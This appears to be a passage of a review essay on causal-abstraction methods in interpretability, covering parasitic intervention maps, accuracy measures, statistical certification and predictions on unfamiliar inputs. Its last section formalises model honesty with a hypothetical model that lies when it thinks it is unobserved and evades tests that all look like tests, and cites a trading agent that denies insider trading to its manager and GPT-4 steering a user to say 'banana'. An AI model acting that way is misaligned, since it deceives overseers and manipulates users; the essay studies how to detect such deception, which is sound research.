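In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more general than rotations. They rotated the whole hidden state, applied an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates, and swapped the first of those two.

They tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters that handles both gender and number agreement well. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences, swapping at the subject's last token, and tested them on 50 others. The richer maps strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs towards the rule's predictions in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

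No linguist would propose that rule, so the result doesn't challenge any linguistic theory. But the same method made a sentence's topic control the sentiment that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to it. When Sutter and colleagues swapped the topic from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into an otherwise identical sentence about a concert, the model became more likely to label the sentiment negative. On new sentences, swaps between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37.

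### Carrying the one in Llama

The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. The MIB benchmark includes the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B also computes a carry. The model gets over 99 percent of two-digit sums right, but researchers had failed to find the carry using rotations.

If the base input is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, then swapping in the source's carry should lower the answer by 10, to 81. With the richer maps, Sutter and colleagues got such swaps to work with high accuracy at layer 20.

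An invented example in a plane shows how this could happen without any carry variable. The first coordinate is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one. The second is 0 on all ordinary sums, but values below −1.5 lower the answer by 10 and values above 1.5 raise it by 10. The base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0), a difference of −2 in the first coordinate. A linear map can add this difference to both coordinates, which gives (−1, −2) and the answer 81. A rotation that swaps the component along the diagonal gives (0, −1), so the answer stays at 91, and no other rotation of this plane moves the second coordinate further from 0.

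Sutter and colleagues then asked whether the carry was tied to the number 10. They trained maps to make the same swap change the answer by n, for each n from 1 to 9, and every map succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time. With n = 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. For each n, there is an algorithm that fits this behavior and gets every ordinary sum right. When n = 3, the algorithm subtracts 3 from the sum if there is a carry, then adds 3 back if the carry variable is 1. Nobody believes that Llama does this, so the success with n = 10 is weak evidence that it carries the one at this point in the network.

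### Checking for a parasite

To examine the map they had found, Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over its two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For the carry, the sums with and without a carry form separate groups along one diagonal, and both groups lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer changes by plus or minus 10 are on either side, along the other diagonal. Moving a sum with a carry to where the sums without one normally lie therefore doesn't change its answer. The results for the gender rule have the same structure.

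For comparison, they trained the same type of map on true number agreement, where "key" should lead to "is" and "keys" to "are". Here the singular prompts lie inside the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts lie inside the region that produces plural verbs, so one direction can both separate the prompts and control the verb. This control shows that the richer maps don't always produce the parasitic pattern, though it is only one example. The angles in such a picture can also mislead, because stretching the plane can turn perpendicular lines into slanted ones. Stretching doesn't change whether prompts lie inside the matching output region, so that is the better sign.

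The other check is ablation, which means removing part of the network and seeing whether performance suffers. Llama normally gets 99.1 percent of the sums right. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane their map found at layer 20, accuracy fell to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. Of the 100 combinations of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that had lost the carry should make far more mistakes. The result also fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same model already represents the sum after layer 18, which would make a carry mostly unnecessary at layer 20.

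However, ablation can mislead whether the drop in accuracy is small or large. A small drop is strong evidence that the removed part was unused, but not proof, because later parts of a language model sometimes compensate for the removal, as Sutter and colleagues note. Llama might also represent the carry non-linearly, outside the plane they removed. A large drop wouldn't rule out a parasite, because removing the direction for verb number should damage a model's grammar even if a map has wrongly joined that direction to gender. Ablation also doesn't help with the gender rule itself, because the unaltered model doesn't follow that rule.

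### What remains open for rotations

Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify a difference, so the gap between the two classes must already be large enough to push every state past the steering threshold, and the states within each class must lie close together along both directions. (The printed proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which moves the output the wrong way, but the argument works with their sum, as in the gender example.) Restricting the search to rotations therefore does not, in principle, exclude parasites.

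The experiments establish less, because the carry result and both parasitic landscapes come from the richer maps. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the gender experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, rotations reached 2.0 at the best layer on a logarithmic scale of odds, against 2.8 for the richer maps. On GPT-2 Medium, both reached about 2.5. Gender should not control verb number in that model either, so the rotations there may be parasitic too. Sutter and colleagues leave this question to future work.

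## How much does a high score on tested inputs establish?

Even if swaps work through the same mechanism that the network uses on ordinary inputs, an IIA of 90 percent leaves open what goes wrong in the other 10 percent of swaps, whether a fresh sample would give the same score, and whether the algorithm describes the network on untested kinds of input. Running more swaps of the same kind answers only the question about sampling.

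### What an average can hide

Constructive abstraction requires all matched interventions to have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues relax this to approximate transformation, which Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use as their starting point. It adds a similarity function Sim that compares the translated state of the network with the state of the algorithm, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that turns all the similarities into one number:

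S_i∼P [ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ]

IIA is the case where S is the mean and Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If S is the minimum instead, IIA becomes a worst-case measure, which is 0 if there is even one failure.

To see how much the choice of S matters, suppose an algorithm describes a network perfectly on 95 percent of inputs, but every swap that uses any other input as base or source fails. If we draw the base and source independently, the IIA is 0.95² = 90.25 percent, the chance that both come from the 95 percent. A second network in which every input fails in about one swap out of ten has about the same IIA, even though the algorithm isn't fully reliable on any input. If the failing inputs in the first network were only 1 percent of the total, its IIA would be about 98 percent. The worst-case measure would be 0 in all these cases.

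The mean is enough for someone who wants to know how a network usually adds numbers, but someone worried about rare misbehaviour may care only about the 1 percent. Sampling can estimate the mean, but it can't rule out a case worse than any it has found.

Failures often arise because a variable in the algorithm combines states that have different effects, as total cholesterol does with LDL and HDL. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, propose treating such a variable as a random choice between the states it covers. This makes the simple model consistent, but its predictions then depend on how often each state occurs. In their example, 90 percent of claims succeed under one cheap insurance plan and 10 percent under another. The overall success rate for cheap plans is 50 percent, but it is 74 percent at one company and 26 percent at the other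 because they sell the two plans in different proportions.

### Sorting the inputs

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern in the failures. They link two inputs if swaps between them in both directions give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Then they search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked.

Their simplest example is a copy of GPT-2 Small that they fine-tuned to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 are comparisons that are each true half the time. They started with a deliberately crude algorithm whose only inner variable is the final answer. At one place in layer 7, DAS matched this variable with an IIA of about 78 percent. The inputs then split into two groups according to whether o1 and o2 were both true. When o1 and o2 are not both true, the answer is o3, so a place that stores only o3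 looks as if it stores the answer.

Such a place should have an IIA of about 81 percent, close to the measured score. A swap fails if o3 is false in the source input (probability 1/2) and "o1 and o2" is true in exactly one of the two inputs (probability 3/8), so 3 swaps in 16 fail. No swap within a group fails, and half of those between groups do. The shortfall from 100 percent therefore comes mostly from a specific mistake in the hypothesis, not from noise. Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and concluded that the model follows the formula as written and not the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

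A similar split appeared in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked about one of them. According to the hypothesis, the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. Only 24 percent of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last, but not for the six in between.

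Selecting inputs after seeing which swaps succeed will produce a high score on those inputs. Li and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict a new prompt's group from sparse autoencoder features. IIA was 98 percent on new prompts that the classifier assigned to the good group, so the boundary between groups is not specific to the original sample.

Li and colleagues' third example is less convincing as a success. They tried to separate the language spoken in a city from other facts Llama-3.1-8B stores about the city. IIA was 14.3 percent overall but around 98 percent within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a swap that does nothing also passes. They conclude that the subspace separates a few large languages and does not represent language in general.

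Pîslar and colleagues instead let the algorithm vary with the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately, and at layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, no single partial sum fitted all inputs, though the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairs. Their combined algorithm can add the first two numbers early for some inputs and keep the numbers separate for others. It sends the remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that computes the whole answer in one step, which is always accurate but explains nothing. They define the strength of the hypothesis as the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial algorithm.

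The trade-off between strength and accuracy is clearest in Pîslar and colleagues' second task, evaluating short logical formulas, which has only 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of just 80 percent, every candidate algorithm covered all the inputs by itself, so that threshold did not distinguish between them. When they required 100 percent, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75 and 88 percent.

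The procedure behind these figures scores each group only by the swaps within it, so it does not test swaps between inputs that belong to different algorithms. It also does not require a rule that a person could use to tell which algorithm an input belongs to. With enough algorithms and small enough groups, a combination could fit almost anything.

### From a sample to the whole test distribution

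Interpretability papers often report a score from a few thousand swaps without an error margin. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of a well-defined quantity, the average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, the tests are independent draws from those distributions, and the researcher fixes their number in advance, then a standard inequality applies. The estimate lies within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of tests n satisfies

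n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445.

In practice, researchers watch the results come in and may stop when the score looks good, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after each test. With probability at least 95 percent, all of these intervals contain the true average, however often researchers check the results.

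The more efficient of his two constructions works like a series of bets. A gambler doubts that the network and the algorithm disagree on as many as 10 percent of swaps, so she bets on each swap at odds that would be fair if the 10 percent figure were correct. If it is correct, her chance of ever multiplying her stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so we can reject the figure if she does. In Asiaee's version, each agreement increases her money by at most 5 percent, so 62 agreements in a row are enough at the maximum bet.

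Asiaee tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. He used a compressed network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer in place of the algorithm. In each test, he swapped each of these units with 10 percent probability. When he kept the units whose activations varied most, the two networks agreed about 99 percent of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify at least 90 percent agreement, while the simpler confidence sequence needed 1,141. When he compressed the network a different way, certifying at least 95 percent agreement took 342 tests with betting and 9,849 without.

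When Asiaee swapped each unit with 50 percent probability instead, the first compressed network's agreement fell from 99 to 69 percent, and none of the compressed networks reached 90 percent. Both figures are correct, so a claim that an algorithm is 99 percent faithful is incomplete unless it specifies which swaps were used.

The guarantee also covers only a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before testing. Studies that use DAS often try many layers and positions and report the best, which favours scores that are high by chance. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a margin of 5 points then requires 1,659 tests instead of 738.

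Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if they give those swaps less weight in the average to compensate. On the digit network, this targeted sampling roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify 90 percent, from 64 to 131, but it is more useful for finding failures.

A certificate of this kind has the same limitations as the score it certifies. The average can be 99 percent even if every swap fails for a group making up 1 in 200 inputs. Asiaee also says that his method does not establish whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. A high score can be certified in the same way even if the swap works through a spurious pathway.

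### Which measures detect a broken abstraction

It is hard to check whether a high score on a trained network goes with a correct abstraction, because nobody knows for certain which abstraction is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated systems whose correct abstractions are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a short program. They matched each system to its correct abstraction by hand, constructed incorrect versions, and applied more than thirty measures from various fields to both. Some measures based on interventions reliably separated correct abstractions from incorrect ones, but measures of how well the outputs or the stored information match did not.

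Some of these measures did better than IIA. In six small experiments, each with a different hidden flaw, IIA detected only two of the flaws. This is partly because it compares only outputs and never changes the parts of the system that the hypothesis leaves out.

Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error (CAE), a measure that detected all six flaws. It averages the discrepancies between the simple model and the detailed one after interventions on one or several variables. It also puts random values into the parts of the detailed model that match no variable, and counts any resulting change as an error. Without this test, CAE missed two of the six flaws.

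However, the extra test can reject a correct hypothesis. In the hand-built equality network, the second hidden layer corresponds to no variable of the circuit, but it carries the signal to the output. If both pairs match and we set the first unit of that layer to 1, the network's answer changes from "yes" to "no", even though the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network. A hypothesis passes the test only if nothing it leaves out has an effect, and constructive abstraction does not require that.

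CAE's perfect result is also somewhat weaker evidence because Méloux and colleagues designed both the measure and the flaws. They supplied the matching by hand, so the benchmark does not test what happens when a search method learns it. They acknowledge that CAE does not rule out a map contrived to pass the test.

Méloux and colleagues compared repeated scores for a correct and an incorrect version of each system. For most of the systems, around 30 interventions were enough to tell the two versions apart. This is far fewer than many of Asiaee's figures because the task is easier than studying a real network, where there is no correct version to compare.

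Rarer errors take more tests to find. In one experiment, transformers ranked the items of a sequence by size, and the incorrect algorithm made a mistake only when the first item was the smallest. This happens in one out of ten sequences of ten items, and one out of fifteen sequences of fifteen. The number of interventions needed to detect the mistake grew in proportion to the sequence length, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that this number does not depend on the depth or width of the network. In general, if a fraction p of tests fail, it takes about 3/p tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is about 300 tests if 1 percent fail, and 30,000 if 1 in 10,000 fail.

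### Kinds of input that nobody tried

If the test distribution never produces the inputs on which an algorithm fails, then p is zero and no number of tests will reveal the failure. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a small model that has two inputs, X1 and X2. The model copies X1 to an inner variable X3, and X3 to the output X5. X2 has no effect on the output.

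The proposed algorithm copies Y1 to Y2, and Y2 to Y3. Suppose we correctly match Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but match Y1 to the irrelevant input X2. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention on X3 and Y2 | Model: X2, X3, X5 | Algorithm: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
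| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows agree, and setting the inner variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The algorithm is therefore a valid abstraction on the restricted range under the post's definition, which considers only interventions on inner variables. But the algorithm falsely implies that X2 determines the output. On the input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 while the model outputs 1. We could expose the mistake by setting X2 alone to 1 on the input (0, 0), but that is the same as running the input (0, 1), which the restriction excludes.

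One commenter replied that an explanation can be limited to a narrow range of inputs as long as it states the range, which here is "X1 equals X2". The post's author agrees that the predictions would then be correct, but denies that the algorithm would be a good explanation of the mechanism, even within that range. The author seems right about this example, where one can see directly which input the model uses. The commenter's approach is still useful for describing typical behaviour.

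A more general argument in the comments is that, for any abstraction valid on n inputs, one can construct another model that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on the next one. The author finds this unsurprising and concludes that researchers need assumptions that rule such models out. The argument applies to any method that relies on a finite number of tests. The two-input example is more useful in practice because it identifies an avoidable problem, which is that two properties always occur together in the test inputs. Researchers can deliberately separate such properties. They can also test on unfamiliar material, as Mueller and colleagues do by including names and objects that appear in none of the public data in their benchmark's private test set.

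### Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found on familiar inputs can still be used to predict if Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly on unfamiliar ones. For each of five tasks, they used DAS to locate the variables of a known or partly known algorithm. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not matter to someone who understands the task, such as writing prices in a different currency, and chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy.

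Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses the new input as a source input. It copies the variable's value from the new input into several base inputs that the model answers correctly, and measures how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the swaps succeed, the model has probably computed the variable as usual, so the method scores the model's answer to the new input as likely to be correct.

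Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of baseline: the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and a probe they trained on hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones, without regard to any algorithm. The table shows results for one change per task. Each score is the probability that a method rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the model's confidence, the table gives the best of several variants.

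| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Model's confidence | Probe at last token of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object identification, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
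| Multiple-choice questions, added distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes they tried, with an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The advantage appears mainly on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. With the new currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86.

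Part of the advantage comes from using the causal variables. When Huang and colleagues trained the same type of probe on these variables instead of the last token, its score for names in another language rose from 0.61 to 0.81, but its score for the multiple-choice questions stayed at 0.69. Much of the gain therefore comes from running the swaps, the method that requires the most computation because each prediction takes several additional runs of the model.

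These results are good evidence that variables found by interventions can stay useful when the inputs change. But the method examines the model's hidden state on each new input, so it can't identify in advance which inputs will cause errors. It can also miss the mistake in the two-input model. Suppose the task is to output X2, so that the model's answer of 1 on the input (1, 0) is wrong. Copying X3 from that run into a run on (0, 0) makes the output 1. One version of the method uses the model's own answer as the expected value, so the output matches and the method rates the answer as correct. Another version computes the expected value from the new input, which gives 0, and so detects the error.

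Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with how well each variable predicted the model's correctness on familiar inputs. Variables with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but once IIA was close to 100 percent, further increases brought no improvement. Some places in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the values there easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They recommend that, when two places match a variable about equally well, researchers choose the one that better predicts the model's success.

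## How would a claim about honesty or deception be written in this language?

In most experiments so far, researchers can work out from the input what value a variable should have, such as the sum of two numbers or the position of the right answer in a list. Honesty is harder to test because it concerns what a model takes to be true, and a model that says something false can be honest but mistaken.

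Consider the claim that a model reports what it takes to be true, whether or not it takes itself to be observed. The formalisation below is an illustration and describes no real model. Suppose the model reads a statement and answers "true" or "false", and some prompts include a notice that staff will read the answer. Three variables are enough:

- B (belief) is 1 if the model takes the statement to be true, and 0 if it takes it to be false.
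- W (observed) is 1 if the model takes itself to be observed, and 0 otherwise.
- R (report) is 1 if the model answers "true", and 0 if it answers "false".

For now, assume that B always matches the facts and that W is 1 exactly when the notice is present. The honest algorithm is R = B. In a rival algorithm, R equals B when W is 1 and the opposite of B when W is 0.

| B | W | R in the honest algorithm | R in the rival |
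|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rival answers "true" exactly when B equals W, which is the comparison that the equality circuit makes three times.

### The swap that separates them

The base input is a true statement with the notice, so B and W are both 1 and both algorithms answer "true". The source input is any statement without the notice, so its W is 0. After swapping in this W, the honest algorithm still answers "true", but the rival answers "false". Swapping in B from a false statement with the notice would not distinguish the algorithms, because both would then answer "false".

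If a network keeps answering "true" after a researcher swaps W, this supports the honest algorithm only if the swapped part of the network encodes W. The honest algorithm predicts that swapping W won't change the answer, but swapping a part unrelated to observation wouldn't change it either. The researcher therefore has to show that the part controls something else that depends on W, such as the model's answer to "Will anyone read this?" Even then, the swap might have missed a second copy of W, because it is hard in general to show that a mechanism is absent.

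For a claim about honesty, R should also be defined precisely, as the answer to which the model gives the higher probability before any random choice. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a model can give a false answer that it rated less likely than the true one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured this by giving two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and a question, such as whether it lists more than five. Ordinary sampling settings ruled out the false answer in most cases, but left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model gave the true answer the higher probability.

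### A lie or a mistake

If prompts without the notice are available, we can tell the honest algorithm from the rival without any swap, because the rival will call true statements false. But a model that does this isn't necessarily lying, since removing the notice might have changed what it takes to be true. In a third algorithm, the mistaken one, B matches the facts when W is 1 and is the opposite of the facts when W is 0, and R always equals B. This algorithm is honest, but it gives the same answers as the rival on every input.

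An intervention on B distinguishes the two algorithms, and so distinguishes lying from being wrong, which ordinary outputs cannot do here. The base input is a true statement without the notice, to which both algorithms answer "false". The source input is the same statement with the notice. The intervention runs each algorithm on the base input but sets B to the value it takes on the source input. In the rival, B is 1 on both inputs, so the answer stays "false", while in the mistaken algorithm B changes from 0 to 1 and the answer becomes "true".

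However, the result depends on which part of the network is taken to be B. Suppose a network runs the rival algorithm and, just before answering, sets a separate part V to 1 if B equals W and to 0 otherwise. A researcher who takes V to be the belief will find that the network passes every test of the mistaken algorithm, since V is the opposite of the facts whenever W is 0 and the answer always follows V. Both algorithms are then correct abstractions of the same network. Whether the network is lying or honestly confused depends on whether B or V counts as its belief, and the definition of abstraction does not determine which one does.

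### When every test looks like a test

Now suppose that W is 1 on every test input. This can happen even if some prompts say "nobody will see this", because the model might still represent the conversation as a test. An interchange intervention copies values that occur on some input, so every swap of W replaces a 1 with a 1. Only the first two rows of the table are left, and the honest algorithm and the rival agree on both, so they will have the same IIA no matter which parts of the network the researcher picks or how many swaps they run. DAS can't locate W either, because its value never varies, and the researcher can't distinguish V from B, because the two are always equal.

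One could still push the hidden state in various directions until the answer changes. But no input would show that the new state stands for "unobserved", and the formal definition provides no translation for a state that no input or combination of swaps produces.

Researchers can partly solve this problem if W depends on several cues. Suppose W is 1 if the prompt contains the notice or reads like an exam question, and every test input has at least one of these features. A researcher who has located a separate variable for each cue can take a prompt that has only the notice and replace its notice variable with the value from a prompt that has only the exam wording. The hidden state then encodes neither cue, so W becomes 0 and the rival's answer flips. This requires a more detailed algorithm than the one above, and the new hidden state may also activate units that are inactive on real inputs.

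### What entitles anyone to call B a belief

The three conditions that Geiger, Harding and Icard apply to the equality circuit (information, use and the possibility of error) come from *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), which formulated them for claims about language models. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone might explain the error by saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation presupposes that some part of BERT represents parts of speech and got this word wrong. For Harding, a property is represented by the whole pattern of hidden states at one place in the network across a task's inputs.

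In the network that contains both B and V, the three conditions favour B, provided the test inputs are varied enough. If half of the prompts include the notice, V matches the facts half the time, so it carries no information about whether a statement is true. B carries complete information, and the network uses it, because flipping B always flips the answer. This holds even when the network lies, since a lie depends on what is taken to be true as much as an honest answer does. But if 95 percent of the prompts include the notice, V matches the facts 95 percent of the time, and the information condition barely distinguishes B from V.

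Honesty differs from accuracy because a model can be mistaken. Suppose a model takes it to be true that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. B is then 1 for a false statement, and an honest model will answer "true". If the researcher instead sets the algorithm's B according to the facts, copying B from this statement into another one should produce "false". The network produces "true", so the swap counts as a failure even though the model is honest. The researcher ought to set B according to what the model takes to be true, but the obvious way to find that out is to ask the model, which presupposes its honesty. Using only statements so well known that a mistake is unlikely reduces the problem, but then the researcher tests honesty only where the model is right.

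Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that when a network seems to misrepresent two different shapes as the same, we can write another algorithm in which the variable has a slightly different meaning and is never wrong. Strictly speaking, the network implements that one. For B, the other meaning might be "people commonly say this", which also fits the statement about the Great Wall. The model would then be reporting popular opinion and would have no false belief about the wall. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two possible reasons for preferring the algorithm in which the network makes a mistake, even though it fits less well. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the algorithm may be simpler and therefore better at predicting new cases. Neither reason is part of the definition of abstraction.

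*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the possibility of error should not be a criterion for representation, because representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, since this makes the resulting claims less general. Whatever the right general theory is, a claim about honesty needs a B that can be wrong, or it becomes a claim about accuracy. The objection about tasks also matters for honesty, because the part of a network that stores the truth of quiz statements may play no role when the model describes its own work. A claim that the model is honest in general would have to cover both cases.

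B must also have its value before the model answers. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which they had chosen. At the moment of "DONE", every run contained the same text and therefore the same hidden states, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. Yet the later answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, both models gave that choice about 99.9 percent of the probability. The models could therefore retain a hidden choice, but their later reports were no evidence that they had made one. Asking a model afterwards what it believed when it answered is unreliable for the same reason, so a researcher has to look for B in the run that produced the answer.

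Harding limits her account to what the parts of a system represent. If some part met all her conditions, we could say that it represents the statement as true. We would also need a theory of belief for whole systems to say that the model believes the statement, and neither her criteria nor causal abstraction provides one.

### Tracking what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies causal abstraction to the related question of how a model keeps track of the beliefs of characters in a story. In each story, two characters working in a restaurant each fill a different opaque container with a drink. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it being filled. The main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each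 experiment used 80 cases with the same structure, all of which the model answers correctly.

The proposed algorithm numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. With each drink, it stores the numbers of the character and container that go with it. When asked about Carla and her cup, it looks for the drink with matching numbers, gets a result such as "the second drink", and then retrieves the word for that drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

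To test this, they used pairs of stories. For example, in the base story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the source story, Carla comes first and pours tea. The hidden state at the last position of the base prompt is then replaced with the one from the source prompt. If that state contains the word for the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains only the drink's place in the order, the model should output "beer", because beer is the first drink in the base story. The model output "beer" for swaps at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" for swaps after layer 56. The result for the earlier layers is strong evidence for the proposed variable, because "beer" isn't the right answer for either story, so copying an answer could not have produced it.

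In other stories, a sentence in the prompt says whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues took that sentence's hidden states from a story in which the character can see and put them into one in which she can't. Between layers 10 and 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Swapping the hidden states of the question and answer instead worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but doing both together did. The researchers conclude that in these layers, while processing the question, the model retrieves information from the sentence about who can see whom. Because each story had only two characters, they could not determine exactly what it retrieves.

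The word "belief" fits the experiments on visibility better than those in which neither character sees the other. When neither sees the other, the variables record who put what where, and the same retrieval would answer "What did Carla pour?" In the visibility experiments, the answer depends on what a character could see. But the characters in these stories have either correct information or none, so the variables never have to represent a false belief. Causal abstraction specifies where the information is stored and how it determines the answer. Calling this a representation of belief is an interpretation, and Prakash and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of conscious reasoning.

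One proposed set of criteria for calling an internal state belief-like is accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence would presumably require, for example, that B not be 1 for both a statement and its negation, which none of Harding's three conditions requires.

The variables in this study concern what characters know, whereas B concerns what the model itself takes to be true. The direction that Tiwari and colleagues studied while Gemma was instructed to answer falsely is a closer candidate for B. It affects the model's answers, but Gemma was lying on request, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that lies for some other reason.

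### What intent adds

Under most definitions, a false report is not enough for deception, even if it contradicts B. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces an illegal trade that it will not admit. In a causal model of this system, neither announcement depends on the other, and nothing depends on what the listener will think.

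Traditional definitions of lying include an intention to deceive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention with a causal model in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are utilities, numbers that measure how well things go for the agent. Ward and co-authors, who published a paper on defining deception in 2023, regard intention as one of the concepts underlying deception.

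Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if, were another action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that action would be just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect. In symbols, an agent with policy π intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

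E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed at its values under π],

where U is the total utility and E the expected value. The full definition allows Y to be fixed only in some circumstances, and requires that no smaller set of variables or circumstances would be enough.

Suppose a trading program has used inside information and can deny or admit this to its manager. Let F be 1 if the manager forms a false belief about the trade. The program keeps its profit, which has utility 1, only if F is 1, so denying yields 1 and admitting yields 0. With F fixed at 1, admitting also yields 1, so the inequality holds (1 ≤ 1) and the program intends the false belief. A second program gives the same denial and misleads the manager equally, but it does so only because it gets utility 1 for saying "no" and 0 for saying "yes". With F fixed at 1, admitting still yields 0, so the inequality fails and the manager's false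 belief is a side effect.

The definition determines what an agent intends from its utilities and its own picture of the world, but for a language model, people disagree about both. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is fixed (again, provided that nothing smaller would be enough). They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when this gives strictly higher utility. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption.

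In one demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. By the behavioural definition, it intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

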